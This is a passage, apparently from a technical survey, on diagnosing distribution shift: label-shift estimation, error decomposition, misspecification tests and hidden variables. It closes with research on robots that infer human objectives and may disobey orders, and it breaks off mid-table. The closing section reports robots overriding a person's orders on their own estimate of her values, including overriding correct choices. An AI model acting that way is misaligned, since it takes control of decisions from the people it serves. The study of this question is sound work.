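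Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared two standard methods of estimating the model's current F1 score without new outcomes. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged subscribers who leave, with recall, the share of leavers whom the model flags. The first method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, which is appropriate if the population has changed. The second, optimal transport, pairs new inputs with old examples and keeps the old outcomes, which is appropriate if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

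| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

Since the recorded inputs cannot identify the cause, Leest and colleagues also use logs from the pipeline. These can show whether each join succeeded, how old a stored value is, or which version of a calculation produced it. Their procedure is as follows:

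1. Compare the logs from the two periods to find which operations changed.
2. Reproduce each fault on old examples with known outcomes, for instance by deleting values at the rate at which the join now fails.
3. Reweight these examples so that the inputs the faults did not affect are distributed as they are now.
4. Run the model on the altered examples and score its predictions. This estimates its current performance.
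5. Undo one fault, leave the others in place, and score the model again. The difference estimates what repairing that fault would gain.

On the subscriber data with missing values, this procedure estimated F1 with an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. Reproducing only the faults or only the population change gave errors of about 0.10. On loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1 than the procedure did.

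Leest and colleagues also simulated five faults over twelve weeks of subscriber data. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped the most. The size of a change in the data was therefore a poor guide to the harm it did. The procedure also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. This fall occurred even without the simulated faults. Step 3 can reproduce only population changes that show up in the unaffected inputs.

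All of these experiments used simulated faults, and in the main ones Leest and colleagues assumed that someone had already identified them. The results therefore support using the method to estimate the harm from a known fault, but they do not show that it can find an unknown one.

### Estimating new outcome frequencies

If the pipeline is sound, the next thing to check is label shift. A random sample of recent outcomes would show how often each outcome now occurs, but outcomes often arrive late. Black box shift estimation, a method from Lipton and colleagues, needs only the classifier's outputs on new inputs and its record on old labelled ones. They describe a classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for pneumonia in August and 5% in January. The true rate in January may not be 5%, because the classifier misses some cases and flags some healthy patients.

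The method assumes label shift, so the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The classifier's output depends on the outcome only through the input, so its rates of hits and false alarms stay the same too. If π is the new base rate of a disease, then

share flagged = hit rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π).

Every quantity except π is known. In the earlier outbreak example, a cough can serve as a crude classifier with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If it now flags 45% of patients, the new base rate is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 50%.

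With more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix C. Its entry C_ij is the share of old examples that the classifier assigned to class i and that belonged to class j. Let μ_i be the share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to class i, and let w_j be the new frequency of class j divided by its old frequency. Then

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

This requires that the old data contain every outcome that now occurs and that C be invertible. C has no inverse if the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, but a designer can check whether C is invertible before deployment.

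The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix accounts for its mistakes, but a weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new patients and a known confusion matrix, the estimated base rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the hit and false alarm rates differ by 70 points, and about 16 if they differ by only 10. The classifier's outputs can also be used to detect label shift. On images of handwritten digits, a two-sample test on the outputs detected it better than tests on the images, and nearly as well as a test that used the true labels.

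### Correcting predictions for the new frequencies

Once the agent knows the new frequencies, it can correct its old predictions. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a patient a 0.30 probability of disease when the base rate is 10%, and the base rate then rises to 50%. The patient's original odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The odds of disease in the population have risen from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9. By Bayes' rule, the patient's odds rise by the same factor, to 3.86, which is a probability of 3.86/4.86, or about 0.79.

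An agent that treats patients who score above 0.5 would now treat this one, without having learned anything new about the disease. This correction requires a calibrated score, unlike the estimate of the base rate. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier on the old examples, weighted by w. Here, each sick patient would count as 5 and each healthy patient as about 0.56.

The correction can do harm if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the disease stays at 10%, but a harmless cold raises the share of healthy people who cough from 10% to 41%. Then 45% of all patients cough, as in the outbreak, and the method again estimates a base rate of 50%. The true probability that a coughing patient has the disease has fallen from 47% to 18%, but the agent would raise its estimate to 89%.

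The agent can detect this mistake from the share of coughing patients only if the formula gives an impossible estimate. If only 5% of patients coughed, for example, the formula would give a negative base rate. Otherwise, as here, the agent needs some outcomes. Testing 50 randomly chosen patients would be enough, because about 25 would be sick if the base rate were 50%, and only about 5 if it were 10%.

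### Sorting alarms by cause

When outcomes are available, the agent can check whether its error rate has changed within each outcome. With two outcomes, this means checking recall and specificity, which is the share of negatives that the classifier leaves unflagged. Label shift doesn't change a fixed classifier's recall or specificity, but it does change its F1 score. If recall and specificity are both 85%, F1 is 0.85 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.36 at a base rate of 5%, because most flagged cases are then false alarms.

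Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, found a drop of this size in simulations, where the change in base rate lowered F1 by 0.49. A changed concept lowered it by 0.60 in another simulation, so a fall in F1 says little about its cause. They therefore split the change in F1 into two parts:

ΔF1 ≈ [∂F1/∂recall · Δrecall + ∂F1/∂specificity · Δspecificity] + ∂F1/∂π · Δπ.

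The bracketed part is the concept term, and the last part is the frequency term. Because F1 is strongly nonlinear in the base rate, they add up many small steps when the change is large. They classify an alarm as concept-driven if the concept term accounts for at least half of the change in F1, and as frequency-driven otherwise.

The test used a monitor that raised an alarm whenever F1 moved more than three standard errors from its reference value. The monitor gave less weight to outcomes as they aged, and the table shows how the rate of this decay affected the results.

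| Approximate memory | Frequency-driven alarms classified correctly | Concept-driven alarms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 outcomes | 74% | 96% |
| 50 outcomes | 93% | 86% |
| 100 outcomes | 98% | 89% |

The method was tested only with two outcomes, a fixed classifier, independent errors, a label for every case, and an abrupt change in frequencies. It also classified alarms caused by noise alone as concept-driven, because chance variation in recall and specificity enters the concept term. An agent that trusted this classification would relearn when nothing had changed, so it should first confirm that the rise is real, for example with one of the monitors for harmful shifts.

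A deferring agent is unlikely to have a label for every case. In another experiment, Prati and de Faria simulated a credit card fraud detection system that learned the outcome of every approved transaction but only a tenth of the flagged ones. The recall computed from the labelled transactions was about 43 percentage points too low. An agent that learns outcomes mainly when it asks its mentor could misjudge its errors in a similar way.

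The decomposition can also identify the wrong cause when there are more than two classes. In a three-class example, Prati and de Faria changed only the frequencies of the first two classes. F1 for the third class fell, and the decomposition attributed the entire fall to a changed concept. This happened because the specificity for a class depends on the mix of the other classes, and the classifier mistook one of the first two classes for the third more often than it mistook the other. Prati and de Faria recommend tracking how predictions are distributed within each true class, since label shift leaves those distributions unchanged.

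"Concept-driven" also covers more here than strict concept shift. Recall can fall because hard cases have become more common, even if P(Y|X) hasn't changed. The classification therefore separates label shift from everything else, and the agent still has to find out whether the inputs or P(Y|X) changed.

### Splitting a rise in error into three parts

Cai and colleagues developed a method for this called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. Let P and Q be the old and new distributions of inputs. Let R_old(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the old relation, and R_new(x) its average loss under the new one. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both periods. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution S, with density proportional to

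p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both p and q are high. The rise in error is then exactly

(E_S[R_old] − E_P[R_old]) + (E_S[R_new] − E_S[R_old]) + (E_Q[R_new] − E_S[R_new]).

The first difference measures the effect of harder but familiar inputs. It compares the model's performance on the old inputs and the shared inputs under the old relation, so it is large if the model already did worse on the shared inputs. The second measures the effect of a changed relation by comparing performance under the old and new relations on the shared inputs. The last compares performance on the shared inputs and the new inputs under the new relation, and it is large if the model does badly on inputs that it rarely or never saw in training.

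Nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The inputs it cannot reliably classify are the shared ones, and they receive the most weight when the losses are averaged. The method needs outcomes from the new period, but fewer than training a new model would.

The table shows the decomposition for the straight line fitted to y = x², using squared error and unlimited data. The original inputs are uniform between 0 and 1.

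| Change | Hypothesis class | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs concentrate in 0.9–1 | Lines | 0.0095 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation becomes x² + 0.5 | Either | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inputs move to 0.5–1.5 | Lines | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Inputs move to 0.5–1.5 | Quadratics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs move to 0.5–1.5 and relation becomes x² + 0.5 | Lines | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
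| Nothing changes | Lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both the inputs and the relation change, the last column rises from 0.15 to 0.40. The line already predicts too low beyond x = 1, and the change in the relation increases that error, but DISDE counts the increase under new inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the inputs move entirely into the range from 1 to 2, the old and new data share no inputs and the decomposition is undefined.

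The employment model was nine percentage points less accurate in Maryland than in West Virginia. DISDE attributed 0.8 points of the fall to familiar inputs that were harder to predict, 6.3 to a changed relation between inputs and employment, and 1.4 to rare or new inputs, each with a standard error of about one point. The changed relation was the correct answer, because Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Marylanders are more educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states.

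Adding education to the inputs and retraining the model on West Virginia data alone raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The relation between inputs and outcome had changed only for the original inputs, which lacked education. But DISDE did not identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst who saw only its three numbers might have paid for a large survey in Maryland instead.

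The numbers can also be an unreliable guide to the remedy. In another experiment, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting that data was enough to raise accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. DISDE's results had seemed to call for new data, because they attributed 5.2 points of the fall in accuracy to rare or new inputs and only 2.0 to harder inputs that were familiar from training.

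### When the average hides a subgroup

An average can also hide where the harm occurs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. This small difference could mean that accuracy fell by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for the rest. One group of patients may also be affected by a change in inputs and another by a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, in which case no single remedy will suit both.

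Their method, SHIFT, tests whether either kind of change has raised the error by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the rise. A deferring agent could use the result to hand over only the affected patients. The explanations need more caution, because SHIFT keeps any set of variables as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. With little data, it may rule out very few. Singh and colleagues leave the final judgement to a human expert.

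### Error that was there before the change

Like the monitors for harmful shifts, these attributions use an earlier period as their baseline, so none explains the error already present then. When nothing changes, DISDE gives zero for all three parts, however badly the line fits. The employment model misclassified 39% of people in Maryland, and DISDE accounted for only about 8 of those percentage points. Most of the rest matches the 30% error rate in West Virginia. Some of that error may be unavoidable, and some may come from other missing variables or a hypothesis class that is too simple.

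A wrong hypothesis class can even cause a rise that DISDE attributes to new inputs, as it does for the line when the inputs move to the range from 0.5 to 1.5. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new examples and retraining in response to such a rise, but here that would only produce another line. Someone has to test the hypothesis class itself to discover that it is wrong.

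## Telling a changed relation from an inadequate hypothesis class

When errors rise after a change in the inputs, the natural response is to refit the model on recent outcomes. If the hypothesis class is wrong, the refitted coefficients can differ from the old ones even when the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

When a straight line is fitted to y = x², as in the earlier example, the best line for inputs between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, the best line becomes y = 3x − 13/6. After refitting, the mean squared misfit is again 1/180. An analyst who saw only the two lines would think that the effect of x had tripled, although the true relation is still y = x². An agent that reached the same conclusion would discard its old data as obsolete, and if an input near 0 appeared again, it would predict about −2.17 instead of about 0.

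The same confusion can arise when people compare studies. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that the best linear fit depends on where the inputs fall if and only if the true relation is curved, a property it calls "nonlinearity". Two research groups studying the same curved relation with the same variables and model can therefore get different slopes if their inputs are distributed differently. A narrow range of inputs also hides the curvature. For a line fitted to x² over a range of width L, the mean squared misfit is L⁴/180, so halving the range cuts the misfit by a factor of 16.

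### Fits that do not depend on the inputs

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, turn this dependence into a definition. Let θ be any quantity that a fitting method computes, such as a slope. It is well specified for a relation P(Y|X) if

θ(P(Y|X), P(X)) = θ(P(Y|X), P′(X))

for every pair of input distributions P(X) and P′(X) from which the method can compute it. For inputs spread uniformly between a and b, the best line through x² has slope a + b, so the slope is not well specified. The best quadratic is x² for any a and b.

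The definition applies to one fitted quantity at a time, so it is weaker than the definition of a correct class. Suppose y = 2x plus noise that grows with x. A class of lines with constant noise does not contain this process, but the fitted slope is 2 whatever the distribution of inputs. The fitted noise level depends on that distribution, so an agent can rely on the fitted model to predict the average outcome but not how far outcomes may stray from it.

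Under standard methods such as maximum likelihood, a correct class guarantees a stable fit, but a wrong class can also produce one. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) gives the extreme case of a class with only one member, whose fit cannot move however wrong it is. Buja and colleagues regard some misspecification as nearly universal in real data, so a sensitive enough test will almost always find that the fit moves. It is therefore more useful for an agent to check whether the fit moves far enough to affect its decisions than whether it moves at all.

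### Reweighting, refitting and enlarging the class

Suppose the agent has outcomes from both periods and the old inputs cover the range of the new ones. It can then make three comparisons:

1. Fit the class to the old data, then fit it again after giving each old example the weight q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the old and new input densities. Both fits come from the same relation, so a difference too large for chance means that the class is inadequate.
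2. Compare the reweighted old fit with a fit to the new data. The inputs now have the same distribution in both, so a difference too large for chance means that the relation has changed. This holds even if the class is wrong.
3. Repeat both comparisons with a larger class.

The ranges 0–1 and 1–2 do not overlap, so this variant draws the old inputs uniformly from 0 to 2 and the new ones uniformly from 1 to 2. The weight is then 2 in the upper half of the old range and 0 in the lower half, so reweighting amounts to dropping the lower half. The table gives the slopes of the lines fitted with unlimited data, including two cases in which the true relation is a straight line.

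| Old relation | New relation | Old slope | Old slope, reweighted | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | x² | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| x² | x² + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2x | 2x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2x | 3x | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Retraining moves the slope from 2 to 3 in both the first row, where only the class is wrong, and the last row, where only the relation has changed. Comparing the old model with the retrained one doesn't distinguish these cases, but the reweighted slope does. The second row has both faults. The wrong class accounts for the step from 2 to 3, and the changed relation accounts for the step from 3 to 4.

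The third comparison confirms the diagnosis, because with the larger class the fit moves only if the relation changed. If the relation did not change, a quadratic fit gives x² on the old, reweighted and new data. If it became x² + x, the fits to the old and reweighted data still give x², but the fit to the new data gives x² + x.

The larger class can also reveal a change that the smaller one misses. Suppose the relation changes from x² to 3x − 13/6, which is the best linear fit to x² between 1 and 2. The linear fit to the new data is then identical to the reweighted old fit, so the second comparison shows no difference. But outcomes have fallen by 1/6 at both ends of the range and risen by 1/12 in the middle. A quadratic fit detects this, because its coefficient on x² drops from 1 to 0.

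Comparing predictions is safer than comparing a single coefficient. If the relation becomes x² + 0.5, the slope stays at 3 and only the intercept changes. Similarly, reweighting the old data to the range from 0.5 to 1.5 leaves the slope at 2 but lowers the intercept by 0.25.

Reweighting can also serve as a temporary repair. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends it when a model is too constrained to fit well everywhere. In the variant, reweighting cuts the line's misfit on the new inputs from 0.089 to 0.0056 without any new outcomes. But the repaired line fits well only between 1 and 2, and it would need refitting if the inputs changed again.

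### Testing the class before anything changes

The first comparison needs no new outcomes, so a designer can run it before deployment. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to the econometrician Halbert White, who in 1981 proposed detecting misspecification by creating an artificial covariate shift. One reweights the data arbitrarily and checks whether the fit changes. In the original example, with inputs between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 0.5 on the lower half of the range and 1.5 on the upper half. With 100 training points, that difference is about seven standard errors, so the designer could have found the fault before the inputs shifted.

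Buja and colleagues applied a similar check to counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. They placed a bell-shaped weight at successive points along each input variable and refitted a linear regression each time. The coefficient on the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high, so a single overall coefficient describes neither group of tracts.

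Such comparisons need standard errors that allow for a wrong hypothesis class, such as those from the sandwich covariance. Buja and colleagues use the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled copies of the data. *maars* (Fogliato, Shrotriya and Kuchibhotla, 2021) provides software that computes several such standard errors for linear regression.

Wen and colleagues offer a check for when a designer knows roughly which shifts to expect, such as older patients or more women. It is a game in which a learner chooses a member of the class and an adversary chooses weights from a permitted set to maximize the learner's loss. The designer compares the worst-case loss of the ordinary fit with the lowest worst-case loss any member can achieve. If the two differ, no single member is best under all the permitted shifts, so the class is inadequate for them.

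The hypothesis class can be inadequate even when the ordinary fit and the best fit against an adversary have equal worst-case losses. Wen and colleagues call such exceptions contrived and report finding none in their experiments, but the line fitted to x² between 0 and 2 is one if the adversary can only move weight between the two halves. The ordinary line has a misfit of 0.089 on each half, and no line does better on both, so the worst-case losses are equal. The class is still inadequate, since a line with slope 3 would have a misfit of only 0.0056 on the upper half. If the adversary can move weight among four quarters, the worst-case misfits differ, at 0.110 for the ordinary line and 0.091 for the best one. Comparing the fitted lines directly reveals the inadequacy in both cases.

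### Inputs that do not overlap

The second comparison, like DISDE, is possible only where old and new inputs overlap. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, explain that if an input never occurs in one of the periods, one can define that period's relation at that input arbitrarily. Suppose the old inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their outcomes follow x², while the new inputs lie between 1 and 2 and their outcomes follow x² + 0.5. Every observation fits both a relation that changed when the inputs moved and one that was always x² below 1 and x² + 0.5 above.

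Fitting a larger hypothesis class helps somewhat in telling the two apart. If a quadratic fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 also predicts the outcomes for inputs between 1 and 2, the relation is unlikely to have changed. If it predicts them badly, the relation may have changed, or the class may still be too small.

Partial overlap makes the comparisons less precise. If the new inputs fall between 1.9 and 2, only 5% of the old examples get nonzero weight after reweighting. In the variant with new inputs between 1 and 2, 1,000 old examples and 100 new ones are enough to compare the fitted lines, because the difference between the reweighted and new slopes has a standard error of about 0.05. The coefficients of a quadratic are much harder to estimate over this narrow range. When the truth becomes x² + x, the coefficient on x rises from 0 to 1, but its estimate from 100 new points has a standard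 error of about 0.4. The prediction at x = 1.5 rises from 2.25 to 3.75 with a standard error of only 0.015, which is another reason to compare predictions rather than coefficients.

### Flexible learners

If nobody knows which terms to add, a random forest can serve as the larger class. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) finds that reweighting independent observations has almost no effect on a standard forest if the average outcome varies smoothly with the inputs, because each tree averages outcomes over small regions where the weights are almost constant. A forest whose predictions change after reweighting may simply have too little data.

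The first comparison is still needed when the model is flexible. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit many kinds of curve, behaves like the straight line when the true function lies outside its class. With more data, it approaches the nearest function in the class, and which function is nearest depends on the weights.

The comparison is less informative for neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. This makes sense because a network that classifies every training example correctly no longer has to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another. So if reweighting leaves such a network unchanged, that is little evidence that its hypothesis class is adequate, and residuals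 on held-out data are a better guide.

### Testing the relation without choosing a class

A statistician can also test directly whether P(Y|X) has changed. An ordinary two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together is unsuitable because it can also reject when only the distribution of inputs has changed. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) makes this point and adds that relatively few works formally test the covariate shift assumption.

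Hu and Lei's test gives each observation the score

V(x, y) = f_old(y|x) / f_new(y|x),

where f_old and f_new are the densities of the outcome at a given input in the two periods. Classifiers estimate the ratio, which is easier than estimating either density. The test then ranks the score of each new observation among old ones, after weighting the old ones to match the new inputs. If the relation is the same, the ranks are uniform. If it has changed, new observations tend to have low scores. Hu and Lei chose this score because the more usual absolute residual can miss some changes, such as one that swaps positive and negative errors.

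*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves a limit on all tests for a changed relation. If the inputs are continuous and a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible unchanged relation, its chance of detecting any particular change is also at most 5%, however much data it uses. This is because exact inputs do not recur, so an unchanged relation could be jagged enough to look like a change. For example, the outcome might always have been x² at inputs whose tenth decimal digit is even and x² + 0.5 at the others. If the inputs then shifted from mostly even tenth digits to mostly odd ones, the data would look as though the relation had changed.

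The data alone don't exclude that explanation, however implausible it is. A test becomes useful once we assume that the relation is reasonably smooth. Lee and colleagues base their tests on assumptions of this kind. One of their approaches reweights the observations from one period so that the inputs match those from the other, then compares the full distributions of inputs and outcomes. This extends the second comparison from fitted lines to the whole relation, including the noise.

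### Model drift relative to a class

An agent also needs to know whether to retrain and, if so, whether to keep its old data. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that the answer depends on the hypothesis class as well as on the shift. It defines a class as having model drift between two periods if no member is close to the best in the class in both. Formally, for some constant C > 0, every member's expected loss in at least one period is more than C above the lowest in the class for that period.

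When the inputs move from 0–1 to 1–2 and the true function stays x², the class of lines has model drift. The best lines for the two periods have slopes 1 and 3, and in at least one period, any given line is at least 1/12 worse than the best line for that period. The class of quadratics has no model drift, because x² is best in both periods.

Hinder and colleagues give a more extreme example with two inputs. The label is positive if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the first period x₁ is always negative, so a linear classifier learns that a positive x₂ means a negative label. In the second period x₁ is always positive, so the classifier has to learn the reverse, even though the relation between inputs and labels never changed.

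They conclude that covariate shift can cause model drift for linear regression and support vector machines, but not for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods or radial basis function networks, which can approximate essentially any relation. The conclusion about trees applies only to those that can grow as large as necessary, because a tree with only two leaves is as limited as a linear model.

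A trained model can stop working even without model drift. A tree trained on inputs between 0 and 1 predicts about 1 at x = 2, where the truth is 4. Some tree does well in both periods, but the agent had no reason to choose it from the old data. The agent needs new examples, and it can add them to the old ones. If it fits lines instead, including the old examples worsens the fit on the new inputs. A line fitted equally to both periods has slope 2 and a misfit of 0.089 on the new inputs, compared with 0.0056 for a line fitted to the new data alone.

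Hinder and colleagues prove that model drift and concept shift coincide for yes-or-no outcomes when the models predict probabilities, the loss is the squared error, and the class is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. Under these conditions, a lasting need to replace the model is proof that the relation changed. The restriction to two outcomes matters because a probability describes a yes-or-no outcome completely. With numerical outcomes, the noise could change while the average stayed the same, and a model of the average would not need replacing.

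### Rising error as a reason to retrain

Many systems retrain when their error rises. Hinder and colleagues prove that rising error is the right signal for retraining if the best achievable loss within the class is the same in both periods and the learner finds the best member given enough data. The original example meets the first condition, because the best line fits equally well on 0–1 and on 1–2. The old line's misfit rises from 0.0056 to 1.34, and retraining would remove the increase. The rise is therefore a good reason to retrain, but not evidence that the relation changed.

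If the best achievable loss does change, the old model's error may not show whether retraining would help. In the variant where inputs narrow from 0–2 to 1–2, the old line's errors have the same distribution as before, because its gap from the curve is symmetric around x = 1. A monitor on those errors raises no alarm, yet retraining would cut the misfit by 94%. If the noise instead doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean squared error rises by 0.03, which could trigger an alarm even though retraining would give the same line.

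Hinder and colleagues tested eight learning methods on eight artificial datasets and three real ones (electricity prices, forest cover and weather). They created concept shift by switching labels and covariate shift by dividing up the input space. Both kinds of shift lowered accuracy for every method and dataset, apart from two inconclusive results under covariate shift. Even the flexible methods lost accuracy when only the inputs changed, so a fall in accuracy was not enough to tell which kind of shift had occurred.

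Training on both periods together better distinguished the two kinds of shift. After a concept shift, the pooled models remained less accurate than models whose data had not shifted, while after a covariate shift the difference was mostly inconclusive. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods gained most from the extra data, while a perceptron, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes gained nothing. An agent with a flexible learner could make a similar comparison. If adding old data worsens its predictions of new outcomes, the relation has probably changed.

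### Variables that nobody recorded

All these tests take the recorded inputs as given. Suppose that y = x + z plus noise, where z is either 0 or 1, is independent of x, and does not appear in the data. If the probability that z = 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the average outcome at any x rises from x + 0.2 to x + 0.7. The old fit and the reweighted old fit are both x + 0.2, the new fit is x + 0.7, and a fit from a larger class of functions of x also rises by 0.5. The diagnosis is therefore that the class was adequate and the relation between x and y changed.

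That diagnosis is correct for x and y. But if someone had recorded z, the relation between the two inputs and the outcome would be the same in both periods, and only the frequency of an input would have changed. The same event is a concept shift for an agent that observes x alone and a covariate shift for one that also observes z. In the employment model that failed in Maryland, z was education. Buja and colleagues take a similar view of observational data in general, holding that no set of input variables is the true one and that regressions with different inputs estimate different quantities.

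The choice of description affects the remedy. An agent that relearns the intercept will predict well until the frequency of z changes again, but if it starts recording z, it can keep one model throughout.

If the noise is small, y − x clusters around 0 and 1 in both periods and only the sizes of the clusters change, which suggests a hidden variable with two values. But if z instead follows a normal distribution whose mean rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the data are exactly what a line with normal noise would produce if its intercept rose by 0.5. No number of past observations of x and y can separate these two explanations, so someone has to measure z or know enough about the process to rule one out.

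A hidden variable can also produce the same signs as a wrong hypothesis class. Suppose y = x + z, where x lies between 0 and 1 and the hidden variable z equals 1 with probability x² and 0 otherwise. The average outcome at x is then x + x². The slope of a line fitted to x will change under reweighting, and adding a quadratic term will stop the change, although y is linear in x and z. The quadratic model will predict the average correctly as long as z depends on x in the same way. If that dependence changes, the three comparisons will point to a changed relation, even though y is still x + z.

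## Robots that test whether any of their hypotheses fits the human

A robot that learns what a person wants can also lack a variable that matters. Its hypotheses are candidate objectives, and its evidence is the person's orders, demonstrations and corrections. If the person cares about something that no candidate includes, more evidence can make the robot surer of a wrong objective, just as a posterior over lines concentrates on the best-fitting line even when every line is wrong. Cohen and Hutter's proofs rule this case out by assumption. A robot can instead test whether any candidate explains what the person does.

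### Orders as evidence about wishes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives orders but may disobey them. In each round, the robot has a new set of possible actions and describes each action a by a list of numbers φ(a), its features. The human values an action at θ·φ(a), the sum of its features weighted by θ. She knows the weights and the robot does not. She orders action a with probability proportional to

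exp(θ·φ(a)/τ),

where the noise level τ measures how erratic her orders are. At τ = 2, if one action is worth 2 points less than another, she orders it about 37% as often. Milli and colleagues write β for this quantity, but later work uses β for roughly its inverse, so here τ stands for noise and β for confidence.

The robot estimates θ from the human's orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its obedience is the probability that this is the action she ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the expected value of the action it takes minus that of the action she ordered. This advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can gain only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never loses on average by acting on its posterior mean, and that it gains unless the human is perfectly rational. The more erratic she is, the more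 the robot eventually gains, although it also learns more slowly from her orders.

In their simulations, each round offered ten actions with ten features, τ was 2, and both weights and features were drawn from standard normal distributions. The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which her orders are most probable. When it had the correct list of features, it did better than a blindly obedient robot, and its obedience fell until it followed only her best orders.

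A robot given irrelevant features in addition to the correct ones was more obedient than a robot given only the correct ones. It still reached the maximum advantage, because it could learn to give the extra features zero weight. A robot missing some of the correct features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative, meaning that blind obedience would have served the human better. When the human makes a choice for reasons such a robot cannot represent, it treats the choice as a mistake and overrides it.

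Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a low, middle or high path, with heights of 0, 1 and 2, and height is the only feature the robot considers. A positive weight on height makes the high path best, and a negative weight makes the low path best. No weight makes the middle path better than both of the others. If the person orders the middle path because it is the only one that stays clear of her laptop, the robot will disobey her, starting with the first order.

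### A test on the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues turn early disobedience into a test. They prove that a maximum likelihood robot obeys the first order it receives if any weights would make the ordered action best, provided that the weights have a sufficiently large upper limit. A robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey such an order, so the test needs the simpler estimate. It works as follows:

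1. Obey the first ten orders.
2. For each of them, estimate the weights from that order alone and check whether the robot would have taken the ordered action.
3. If it would have agreed with less than a share 1 − ε of the orders, where ε is small, keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on an estimate from all the orders.

In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

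But the test can easily fail to detect that one feature is missing. Each action can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and an action can be best only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. With ten actions whose features are normally distributed, only two actions can be best for a robot with one feature. The average is between five and six with two features, and about eight with three. With nine or more features, all ten actions are corners, so the robot can explain any single order. A robot that knows nine of the ten features the human cares about will therefore agree with every order and pass the test. The test is more useful when most of the features are missing, or when the robot has many more actions than features.

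The test checks each order separately, so a change of mind between two orders does not cause a false alarm about a missing feature. With nine or more features, even random orders would not raise an alarm. The test also runs only once, so it cannot detect a feature that starts to matter after the tenth order.

### Inferring confidence along with the objective

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a test that combines all the evidence. They assume that a person who guides a robot arm produces the motion x with probability

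P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) contains the features of the whole motion and θ·Φ(x) is its cost. If β is zero, every motion is equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always chooses a motion with nearly the lowest cost. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead start with a prior over pairs of θ and β and update both by Bayes' rule. They call β the situational confidence, because it is high when some objective explains the person's input and low when none does.

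Doubling θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so β is meaningful only if the length of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues set that length to 1. The same scaling explains another result from Milli and colleagues, that a maximum likelihood robot acts the same way whatever noise level it assumes.

The three paths for the cup show how the inference works. With height as the only feature, θ is either 1, for a person who wants the cup low, or −1, for one who wants it high. The table gives the probability of each choice.

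| Choice | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low path, if she wants it low | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
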